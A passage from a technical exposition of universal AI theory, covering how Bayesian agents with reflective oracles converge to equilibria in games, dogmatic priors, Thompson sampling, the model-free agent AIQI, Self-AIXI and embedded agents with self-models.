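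Measure future reward as a weighted average in which the current round has weight $1-\gamma$ and all later rounds together have weight $\gamma$. Take an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, and suppose that agent 2 shows heads in the current round with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, where $\delta$ is positive. Agent 1 could show heads now and toss fair coins from then on, which would earn it

$$(1-\gamma)\big(\tfrac12+\delta\big)+\gamma\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12+(1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

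Either agent can secure 1/2 by tossing fair coins throughout, so each earns at least $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the equilibrium. Their rewards add up to 1, so neither earns more than $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. Agent 1 can't gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, so $(1-\gamma)\delta$ is at most $2\varepsilon$.

With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this keeps $\delta$ below 0.0023. Actual play is $\varepsilon$-like the equilibrium, so its probability of heads can differ from the equilibrium's by at most another $2\varepsilon$, or 0.002. Agent 2's actual probability of heads is therefore within 0.005 of 1/2, and the same holds for tails and for agent 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the probabilities are within about 0.022 of 1/2. For any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, the margin shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so patient agents also end up near 50-50.

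Early in the game, the agents may play far from equilibrium. If agent 1 thinks that agent 2 will show heads with probability 0.6, and cares only about the current round, it shows heads for certain. Dominance guarantees that both agents' predictions become accurate, and then this can't go on in every round, because the agent about to lose would switch.

The conflict disappears only if heads and tails have exactly equal values for each agent. A best response can give both actions a positive probability only when their values are equal. We have just seen that both probabilities are eventually close to 1/2, so from some round on, the values must be equal in every round. The agents' randomness comes from the oracle, so its answers when comparing these equal values must be close to fair coin tosses.

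### How the class avoids Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar proved that in games like matching pennies, no beliefs satisfy learnability, caution and symmetry, purity, and consistency together. The oracle class satisfies all of these except purity. It satisfies learnability because agents with belief $\zeta$ learn to predict every policy in the class. It satisfies caution and symmetry because modifying a policy in the class, for example by doing the opposite, gives another program with access to the oracle. It satisfies consistency because it contains the best responses to $\zeta$.

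For the class to be pure, every randomising policy in it would need a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that takes only actions the original might take. Wyeth and colleagues give a counterexample, a policy that queries the oracle in round $t$ about whether the $t$-th program in the list, $T_t$, would show heads with probability greater than 1/2 after the current history. The policy shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no.

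If $T_t$ is deterministic, the oracle's answer is definite, so the counterexample policy is certain to show the opposite side to $T_t$ in round $t$. The list contains every deterministic policy in the class, so in some round each of them takes an action that the counterexample is certain not to take. The counterexample is also in the list. In the round with its own number, it asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite, so the oracle has to answer with a fair coin flip. The counterexample is therefore not deterministic, and there is no contradiction.

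The agents have to randomise because part of Nachbar's argument still applies. The class contains the evil twin of each of its deterministic policies, so none of those policies is a best response to $\zeta$ after every history.

Deterministic best responses exist, but they are outside the class. An agent that always showed heads in a tie would be just as rational by its own beliefs, but its opponent's beliefs might contain no grain of truth about it. The convergence theorem therefore depends on how the agents break ties, which a standard definition of rationality does not specify.

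### Why exact ties are possible

Foster and Young showed that learning fails in matching pennies for almost all rewards drawn from a continuous distribution, because exact ties then almost never happen. Programs with a given oracle can compute only countably many rewards, and a continuous distribution gives any countable set probability zero, so both theorems can be true. With a typical real-valued reward, an agent could not rely on its best response being in the class, and the grain of truth might be lost.

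This still doesn't explain how the ties come about. With the earlier example's slightly altered rewards, agent 2 is indifferent in a single round only if it expects heads with a probability of exactly 1.03/2.01. In Foster and Young's argument, such a match between forecast and rewards is a coincidence. With a reflective oracle, the match need not be a coincidence, because the oracle must give consistent answers about programs that include the agents' own, and those contain the agents' rewards.

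Wyeth and colleagues point out that the oracle also influences the forecast directly, through programs that may stall. Suppose that the programs in an agent's mixture output heads with a total probability of 0.35, output tails with 0.40, and stall with 0.25. The forecast for heads can then be anything from 0.35 to 0.60, depending on how the oracle assigns the missing 0.25. That range includes both 1/2 and 1.03/2.01.

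Choosing the oracle after the rewards are drawn would not extend the result to Foster and Young's set-up, where rewards are randomly drawn real numbers. For any infinite sequence, some reflective oracle makes that sequence computable, so we could choose an oracle that encodes the rewards. But each agent could then use the other's private rewards in its forecasts, which the set-up excludes.

Assuming computable rewards is reasonable, at least for artificial agents whose rewards are numbers in a machine. Exact ties are harder to assume for real agents. An agent that could only estimate the values of the two actions would nearly always find one slightly higher, and if it simply took that action, it would not randomise.

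### What changed between 2016 and 2025

Much of this construction was already in the 2016 conference paper by Leike and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, that optimal policies are computable with the oracle, and that mutual best responses exist. They also constructed a dominating mixture of environments, dividing by completed probabilities of the earlier percepts as $Q$ does for actions. Their proofs used two actions and encoded percepts as strings of bits.

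The earlier paper stated that convergence for Bayesian agents in a repeated game followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's result, provided that every agent knew the game and knew that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of policies required, and that agents don't have to know the others are Bayesian. Their 2025 paper supplies the class, the policy $\zeta$ and the proof, and extends the oracle to larger and differing sets of actions.

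The 2025 theorem also has a weaker conclusion, that play comes to resemble an approximate equilibrium. In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that each agent's policy would eventually be an $\varepsilon$-best response to the others. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't imply that, because an agent may stay wrong about how its opponents would react to actions it never takes.

### What the theorem leaves out

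The theorem covers games in which the same round repeats forever and each agent knows its own rewards and sees every action. All the agents must use the same reflective oracle, an assumption that is hard to justify for strangers.

Even when these conditions hold, the equilibrium is only approximate. *Limits to rational learning* (Levy, 2015) addresses whether play must eventually resemble an exact equilibrium, a question Kalai and Lehrer had left open. Norman notes that it need not under their strict measure of closeness. The theorem also doesn't determine which approximate equilibrium the agents reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it allows both lasting cooperation and lasting defection if the agents are patient.

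The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, although dominance does limit the total prediction loss. With simplicity weights, if the shortest program for agent 2's policy is 2,000 bits long, agent 1's total loss is at most 2,000 bits, however long the game lasts. The program has to contain the code for $\zeta$ and for the best response, along with agent 2's rewards and discount factor, so it need not be very long if the rewards are simple. With several opponents, the limits for each one add up. As in single-agent prediction, these limits don't restrict when the losses occur.

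We also couldn't be sure of seeing equilibrium play by running the agents on a computer. If we choose a limit-computable oracle, a program can approximate each agent's action probabilities after any history, but it can't determine when the approximations are accurate enough to use.

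## What happens when the agents do not know the game?

The convergence theorem for repeated games assumes that each agent knows its own rewards. An agent that knows the rules of matching pennies and can predict its opponent's next move can work out what it would earn by showing heads or tails, even if it has never shown one of them. An agent that has to learn its rewards from experience learns only about the actions it takes. It may never correct a false belief that some other action would be disastrous, because the belief keeps it from trying that action.

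Leike and colleagues study agents that do not know the game. Each agent considers every environment that a program with the shared reflective oracle can generate, including the one formed by the actual game and the other agents. Its beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, even if it starts without knowing that other agents exist, but it can still hold false beliefs about actions it avoids.

### A prior that forbids deviation

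*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how bad this can get. Start with any universal mixture $\xi$, any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the agent's first departure from $\pi$ onwards, $\nu$ pays a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Now combine the two:

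$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This mixture is still universal, because every environment in $\xi$ keeps a positive, though smaller, weight. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior dogmatic.

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so no experience can favour one over the other. The weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and that of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If we measure future reward as a weighted average between 0 and 1, deviating earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. The agent therefore values any deviation at

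$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon$$

or less. Whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from following $\pi$, following $\pi$ is its only optimal choice. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it sticks to any policy that it expects to earn more than one per cent of the maximum.

Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. An AIXI with this prior also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. In a row of slot machines, it can stay forever at the first one that pays anything. However, Leike and Hutter mention that the Bayes-optimal policy does approach the best possible one if every hypothesis describes a fully observed world in which the agent can recover from any mistake, and if the agent looks further ahead as time passes.

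Leike and Hutter agree that dogmatic priors are unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. One candidate rule requires that the universal machine behind the prior and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. A dogmatic machine can satisfy this rule. It needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to simulate the standard machine, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. For the standard machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the extra program mainly has to describe $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which is also short if $\pi$ is something like "always show heads". The rule also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard.

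### Two dogmatic agents

Leike and colleagues apply this construction to matching pennies. Agent 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and agent 2 always shows heads. Agent 1 wins when the coins match, so it wins two rounds in three and agent 2 wins the third. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted average of future rewards never falls below 0.63 for agent 1 or below 0.29 for agent 2. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, each agent has a dogmatic prior under which its own policy is the only optimal one.

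Both agents come to predict their own rewards correctly, and both priors contain a grain of truth. Still, either agent could win every round, agent 1 by always showing heads and agent 2 by showing tails, tails, heads in step with its opponent. Agent 2 doesn't know the rules, so it doesn't know that tails wins when it predicts that agent 1 will show heads, and it believes that if it showed tails it would never be rewarded again. The agents never approach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium for small $\varepsilon$, and Leike and colleagues conclude that no meaningful convergence result for Bayesian agents in unknown games is possible without further assumptions about their priors.

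### What Bayesian agents do converge to

Kalai and Lehrer proved a weaker result in 1995, which Meulemans and colleagues restate for general games. It uses subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about its environment, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything the agent will experience while following that policy. The beliefs may be wrong about anything else.

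Agents in a general game also have private histories, because each sees only its own percepts. Suppose the game shows both agents the same random digit in the first round. From the second round on, each can base its actions on the digit, so their play can be correlated even though they never communicate. Game theorists model this with private signals that agents receive before the game. When each agent's policy is a best response given its signal, the result is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. For example, two drivers at a crossing are in a correlated equilibrium when each obeys their own traffic light. In Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, we treat the game from time $t$ onwards as a new game and the private histories up to $t$ as its signals.

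If every agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a time after which the agents are always in an $\varepsilon$-subjective correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent plays an exact best response to its beliefs, and with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ over the private histories, every agent's probabilities for its own future experience are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones.

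In repeated games with known rewards, Kalai and Lehrer could turn a subjective equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium with the same play by changing how the agents would respond to deviations. This doesn't work if an agent is wrong about the rewards, because changing the other agents' policies cannot make the game give a low reward for an action that in fact earns a high one.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the equilibrium concept rules out almost nothing in this case. For any game and any set of deterministic policies, one per agent, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective equilibrium. For example, each agent's beliefs could be correct as long as it follows its policy, but predict zero reward forever once it deviates. Since rewards cannot be negative, no deviation looks better to the agent than its policy, and nothing it experiences contradicts its beliefs.

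A theory of play makes a prediction only if it rules something out. Nash equilibrium, for example, rules out cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But no record of actions could show that the agents were not in a subjective equilibrium, because for any record, some set of deterministic policies produces it. Subjective equilibrium does restrict agents that randomise. An agent that sometimes takes each of two actions learns what both lead to, and it is playing a best response only if they are equally good.

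The result also lets us choose the beliefs to suit the policies. If we fix the agents' priors first, their play may be quite predictable, but the prediction comes from those priors. Bayesian agents explore to some extent because they value information that could improve their later rewards, but a dogmatic agent doesn't, because it expects to lose nearly all its reward if it explores.

### Asymptotic optimality

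One way out is to require more than rational play given the agent's beliefs. Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve in the true environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the value of the agent's actual policy $\pi$. The policy is asymptotically optimal in mean for a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty .$$

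The shortfall in brackets is how much worse the agent does than one that knows the environment and starts from the same history. It is calculated from the true environment, so the agent can't reduce it merely by believing that it is doing well. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails even a weaker test, which only requires the average shortfall over time to approach zero.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, passes the test. The agent keeps a Bayesian posterior over environments, but instead of planning against the whole mixture it repeats three steps:

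1. Draw one environment $\rho$ at random, with probabilities given by the current posterior.
2. Follow an optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Update the posterior on everything that happened, and draw again.

The number of steps is the effective horizon, the shortest time after which less than about a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight is left:

$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\Big\{k:\ \frac{\Gamma_{t+k}}{\Gamma_t}\le\varepsilon\Big\},\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i .$$

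With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t=0.001$, for example, the horizon is 66 steps. As $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks towards zero, the stretches grow longer. They have to be long because some plans yield a reward only at the end. If a reward lies twenty steps down a corridor, an agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step may keep turning back before reaching it.

In the matching pennies example, suppose agent 2 has only two hypotheses left. It gives weight 1/11 to the true environment, in which agent 1 keeps repeating its pattern, and 10/11 to a version in which deviating from always showing heads leads to hell. These are the weights of a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$. A Bayes-optimal agent values deviating at no more than 1/11, or about 0.09, and always showing heads at at least 0.29, so it never deviates.

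An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws the true environment in one stretch out of eleven, on average, and then acts as if it were certain of it. In that stretch it shows tails against heads and wins. This reward had probability zero under hell, so hell's weight drops to zero at once. The chance that the agent goes 50 stretches without drawing the true environment is under one per cent.

The general argument is roughly that the true environment keeps some posterior weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and trying its optimal policy. Most of the remaining weight must then belong to hypotheses that predict an approximately correct reward for that policy. Each of these hypotheses predicts at least as much reward from its own optimal policy, and the agent tests that prediction whenever it draws the hypothesis. Hypotheses whose predictions are false lose weight, so the agent ends up mostly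 following policies that are nearly optimal in the true environment.

### Why the sampling agents can model each other

For several such agents to learn about each other, their policies have to belong to the class of policies that programs with the oracle can follow. There is a small obstacle, because a policy depends only on the history, and the hypothesis that the agent drew is not part of the history. Wyeth and colleagues remove it by averaging over the hypotheses the agent might have drawn. If the current stretch began at time $t'$, the probability of the next action is

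$$\pi_{TS}(a\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\rho}w(\rho\mid h_{<t'})\,\frac{\pi^*_\rho(a_{t'}\dots a_{t-1})}{\pi_{TS}(a_{t'}\dots a_{t-1})}\,\pi^*_\rho(a\mid h_{<t}).$$

Here $w(\rho\mid h_{<t'})$ is the posterior weight of $\rho$ when the agent made its draw. The fraction is the probability that $\rho$'s optimal policy would take the actions since then, divided by the agent's overall probability of taking them, given the percepts in between. Actions that fit $\rho$'s policy make it more likely that the agent drew $\rho$.

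A program with the oracle can estimate every part of this formula. It can estimate the probability each environment gave to past percepts, and from that the posterior. The class already contains an optimal policy for each environment. So when all the agents use Thompson sampling, each agent's personal environment is still among the others' hypotheses.

The prior's weights must sum to 1, and a program must be able to estimate them. Simplicity weights such as $2^{-K}$ sum to less than 1, so an agent that tried to draw from them might wait forever for a hypothesis. The oracle completed the mixture of policies $\zeta$ despite the same gap, but Thompson sampling needs the weight of each hypothesis, not just a good overall prediction. Wyeth and colleagues consider having the oracle complete each weight separately, but it is unclear whether the results would still sum to 1. A simple alternative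 that meets both requirements is to give the $k$-th program in the list the weight $2^{-k}$, though this makes the prior depend on the order of the list.

### Convergence in unknown games

Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents' policies are in the oracle class and asymptotically optimal in mean, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ the probability that any given agent is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. The game can be any that a program with access to the oracle can generate. It doesn't have to repeat, and the agents don't have to see each other's actions.

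The proof starts from the earlier results, which imply that each agent's expected shortfall tends to zero because its personal environment is in the class. The shortfall is never negative, so the probability that it reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most its expected value divided by $\varepsilon$. If the expected shortfall is 0.001, for example, an agent fails to play a 0.05-best response with probability at most 2 per cent. For two agents, the probability that at least one fails is at most 4 per cent. For any fixed number of agents, the probability that they are in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium therefore tends to 1.

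If the reflective oracle is limit-computable, so is Thompson sampling. A single set of limit-computable policies therefore converges in this sense in every computable game.

The agents' policies come close to equilibrium, whereas the theorem for known repeated games shows this only for their play. But the agents may respond poorly after histories that never occur, since they cannot learn about those. They may also lapse occasionally at any time, as long as the probability of a lapse tends to zero.

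### What exploration costs

An agent that uses Thompson sampling knowingly acts against its own interests. When agent 2 tests the threat of hell, it gives up a policy worth at least 0.29 for one that it values at 0.09. It may follow the worse policy for dozens of steps, or for 688 steps when $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_t=0.001$.

The threat in the example was empty, but the agent would have tested a real one too, because its evidence beforehand is the same in both cases. If the threat is real, the agent almost certainly ends up in hell, where every policy earns 0. Its shortfall there is 0, so it counts as optimal from then on. Leike and Hutter make the same objection to the weaker optimality test, which AIXI fails, because an agent can pass it by walking into a trap. Tor Lattimore designed the agent BayesExp to pass that weaker test, and it has to take actions that it knows are very likely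 to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The same applies to the theorem about several agents. The equilibrium they reach can be one for whatever is left of the game after their experiments. If an agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma defects once to explore, an opponent that punishes any defection forever will never cooperate again, and mutual defection is then an equilibrium.

Learning is also not guaranteed to be fast. If the hypotheses that would lead an agent to try a valuable action have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, the agent takes about a million stretches, on average, to try it. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality for general agents would be.

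### An agent without a model of the world

All the agents so far predict percepts and plan with those predictions. Much of practical reinforcement learning is instead model-free, meaning the agent learns directly how much reward tends to follow each action. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe the first model-free universal agent proven to act close to optimally in general environments. They call it AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, where $Q$ is the standard symbol for the value of an action.

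AIQI predicts its own return, the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. It uses a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors, each of which maps a history and an action to a probability distribution over returns. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks a random action.

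The agent doesn't learn the return from step $t$ until $H$ steps have ended, so it can't add each return to its history immediately. Kim and Lee therefore use $N$ separate mixtures, where $N$ is at least $H$, and each one handles every $N$-th step. By the time a mixture has to make its next prediction, the return it last predicted is known.

For any $\varepsilon$, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that, with probability 1, its shortfall eventually stays below any level higher than $\varepsilon$. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this in general for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Kim and Lee's conditions are as follows.

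| Setting | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Probability of a random action, $\tau$ | At most 0.001 |
| Number of levels for returns, $M$ | At least 1,000 |
| Steps counted in a return, $H$ | 66 |
| Number of separate mixtures, $N$ | At least 104 |

AIQI does well even though it never plans ahead. If its predictions are accurate, no plan that departs from its policy for only a few steps can earn more. After its last departure, such a plan follows AIQI's own policy. AIQI already chooses the best action on that assumption, so the last departure gains nothing and we can remove it. Repeating this removes all the departures. Longer plans can gain little, because discounting makes distant rewards hardly matter.

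The predictions also have to be accurate after actions that AIQI would not normally take, so it needs to explore randomly. Learning this way can be extremely slow. With the settings above, the proof involves plans of up to 39 steps. If there are two actions, random exploration alone produces a particular 39-step plan with a probability of about $10^{-129}$. AIQI may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

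Constant exploration is also dangerous. Suppose one of two actions always pays 1 and the other leads to hell. AIQI takes the fatal action by chance about once in 2,000 steps, so it will almost surely take it eventually. Yet at any moment before then, the risk lowers its discounted value by only about 0.005, well within the permitted 0.1.

AIQI needs its own grain of truth, meaning that each of its mixtures must include the true distribution of returns. That distribution depends on how AIQI will act, and therefore on the mixtures themselves. AIXI in an ordinary computable environment doesn't have this circularity, because it predicts only percepts. Kim and Lee solve the problem with a reflective oracle. If the mixtures contain every return-predictor that a program with the oracle can estimate, and the oracle can break ties at random, the true predictor is among them.

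Kim and Lee extend the result to several agents. If every agent's mixtures contain a grain of truth, each policy eventually becomes an $\varepsilon$-best response to the others, so the agents converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with probability 1. Thompson sampling guarantees this only with a probability that tends to 1, but it does so for every $\varepsilon$ at once, whereas AIQI's designer has to choose $\varepsilon$ in advance.

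AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's behaviour. Suppose both watch a chess player who opens well but always blunders later. AIQI learns that the good openings lead to losses, because they did for that player, and may avoid them. AIXI learns the rules of the game and can work out better moves to play after those openings. Kim and Lee prove that there are cases where AIXI would learn to act optimally from another agent's history and AIQI would not get close to optimal.

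## How can an agent's model of the world include the agent?

AIQI predicts how much reward it will collect, which depends on what it will do later. AIXI instead searches through possible future actions and assumes that it will carry out the best plan. It treats its actions as inputs that come from outside the environment.

AIXI assumes that it will act as it plans, which can be false. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because its hypotheses predict how the environment responds to its actions but not the actions themselves. An agent with a self-model, a probability distribution over its own future actions, could learn to stay out.

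### Self-AIXI plans one step ahead

A self-model can also save computation. AIXI plans again after every percept, which wastes the computation from its previous search. Game-playing systems such as MuZero instead train a network to predict the moves their search selects, then use the network to guide later searches. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines a universal agent, Self-AIXI, that works in a similar way.

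Self-AIXI keeps two mixtures. One is a mixture $\xi$ over environments, which it updates on its percepts. The other is a mixture $\zeta$ over policies that it might itself be following, which it updates on its own actions. At each step it takes an action

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$ is the discounted reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI chooses the best action for every later step too, whereas Self-AIXI chooses only the current one.

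Suppose a corridor has three doors, and at each door the agent can go through or turn back. Going through all three earns 1. Turning back earns 0.3 at the first door and nothing at the other two. The agent plays many rounds, each starting at a random door. At first, its self-model gives it a 50% chance of going through each door. Without discounting, the choices have the following values.

| | Turning back | Going through, at first | Going through, once the self-model predicts it with probability 0.9 |
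|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At first the agent turns back at door 1, because it doubts that it would go through the other two. But it always goes through in rounds that start at door 2 or 3, and once its self-model has learned this, going through door 1 becomes the better choice. Because the self-model stores the results of earlier choices, the agent now acts like a full planner, although it has never searched more than one step ahead.

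Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, but the proof rests on assumptions that they leave open. It first assumes that the class of policies behind $\zeta$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The predictions of $\zeta$ then merge with what the agent does, so picking the best single action earns hardly more than $\zeta$ already expects. Let $\beta$ be an upper bound on this one-step gain, and let $\Delta(h)$ be the amount by which the value of following the self-model falls short of the best possible value. Any shortfall beyond $\beta$ must come from later steps:

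$$\Delta(h)\le\beta+\gamma\,\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big].$$

The maximum is a problem because it covers actions that the agent never takes, and the agent learns nothing from experience about how it would behave after them. The proof therefore assumes that the largest expected shortfall after any action is, on average, at most $1+\alpha$ times the shortfall after the agent's own action, with $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$. Applying the inequality repeatedly then gives an average shortfall below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.001$, this bound is about 0.018, and it shrinks to zero as $\beta$ does.

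Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy", and conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion. In Wyeth's example, an agent on one island wants to swim to a better one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to drown.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step for staying, 0 for jumping in, 1 at every later step if it swims, and 0 forever if it drowns. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $p$ be the probability that the agent's self-model assigns to swimming. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, staying is worth 0.5 and jumping is worth $0.9p$. If $p$ is below 5/9, the agent therefore stays and never finds out what it would do in the water.

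The best plan from the island is worth 0.9 and staying is worth 0.5, so the shortfall after staying is 0.4. The shortfall after jumping is $1-p$. The condition therefore requires $1-p<0.4/0.9$, or $p>5/9$. In this example, the condition holds only if the agent already trusts itself enough to jump.

The assumption about the agent's own policy is also hard to satisfy. Adding the policy to the class changes $\zeta$, which may change the policy, much as adding tit for tat to the grim-trigger policies produced best responses outside the class. Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI can learn to act optimally in every environment in a class if some policy can, and if the self-model is nearly as good as that policy after every history. But they have not found an interesting class where the second condition holds.

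### Joint AIXI and its missing probability

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about itself and about the environment separately, so its own actions never count as evidence about the world. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ of actions and percepts, then plans with the resulting predictions of percepts. A program's weight in the mixture depends on how well it has predicted both the actions and the percepts, so a program that describes the environment perfectly can lose weight because it predicts the agent's actions badly.

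Predicting with the joint mixture can go wrong in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward. Each reward in the history then copies the action before it, but the universal mixture can fail to learn this pattern if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the total probability the joint mixture gives to the correct rewards can fall to zero. AIXI's mixture always gives them at least a fixed positive probability, so the joint mixture doesn't dominate it.

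Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling the predictions to sum to 1 fixes the failure in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. So on the harmful sequences, the probability of the wrong reward must become negligible compared with that of the right one. The lost probability is instead the probability that the program stalls and no reward arrives. Wyeth and Hutter think rescaling is unlikely to work in environments that involve chance, but this is still an open problem.

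Wyeth and Hutter also mention a hybrid mixture, which predicts percepts with the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. This hybrid dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint mixture.

### An agent with beliefs about universes

The embedded Bayesian agent of Meulemans and colleagues also has a single mixture, but they want its class of hypotheses to include the process that really generates the history, with the agent as part of it. Each hypothesis $\lambda$ is a universe, which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates the weight of each universe twice per step, once for the action and once for the percept:

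$$w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)=w(\lambda\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})},\qquad w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_te_t)=w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\lambda(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the average of all the universes' predictions under the current weights. Its predictions of actions, $\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})$, are the self-model, and its predictions of percepts, $\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, are the environment model. The agent repeats three steps:

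1. **Act.** Find a policy that maximises expected reward under the environment model, and take the action it chooses.
2. **Observe.** Receive a percept.
3. **Update.** Revise the weights using both the action and the percept.

This version plans over an infinite horizon and ignores the self-model when it chooses an action. But each action it considers changes the weights it gives to possible universes, which changes its predictions. Suppose it gives equal weight to two universes. In universe A, the agent presses the left button with probability 0.8, and a light turns green with probability 0.9. In universe B, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The button doesn't affect the light in either universe.

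If the agent presses left, the weight of A rises to 0.8, and the agent expects green with probability $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. If it presses right, it expects green with probability 0.26. An agent rewarded for a green light therefore follows evidential decision theory and presses left, because doing so is evidence that it lives in universe A. A causal version would not update on the actions it considers, and would expect green with probability 0.5 either way.

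Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version partly because it can let an agent cooperate with its copy, and partly because systems such as language models also learn such conditional probabilities. They acknowledge that an ordinary agent would behave identically to the evidential one if it were certain that its environment produced percepts with the probabilities $\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. But the two agents would differ if they explored by Thompson sampling, since the ordinary agent would have only one hypothesis to sample.

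If $\rho$ dominates the true universe, its predictions of both actions and percepts merge with the true distribution. Dominance is a more demanding condition here than for AIXI, because the true universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its prior. Changing the prior therefore changes the universe the agent has to learn. In the example, the agent presses left every time. Neither universe predicts this, so neither can be the true one.

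### Why every action must keep a positive probability

The environment model is a ratio, $\rho(e\mid ha)=\rho(hae)/\rho(ha)$. If the agent were certain that it would not take action $a$ after history $h$, the numerator and denominator would both be zero, so it could not predict what $a$ leads to or compare $a$ with other actions. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require $\rho$ to give every finite history a positive probability, whichever action comes next. They call this a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe that generates all actions and percepts uniformly at random is enough to meet this requirement.

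The requirement makes every prediction well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose a universe in which the agent always goes left has weight 0.999, and the random universe has the remaining 0.001. Going right would rule out the first universe, so the agent would expect random percepts from then on. Even if the environment of the first universe held a large reward to the right, it would not affect the agent's choice.

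An embedded agent can also have a new kind of dogmatic belief, where it treats any departure from its usual behaviour as strong evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward, and so never changes its behaviour. Wyeth raises a related question about an agent that reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its future decisions. Division by zero cannot occur, but it is still an open problem what such an agent would do as some of its actions become extremely improbable.

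### How a reflective oracle puts the agent in its own class

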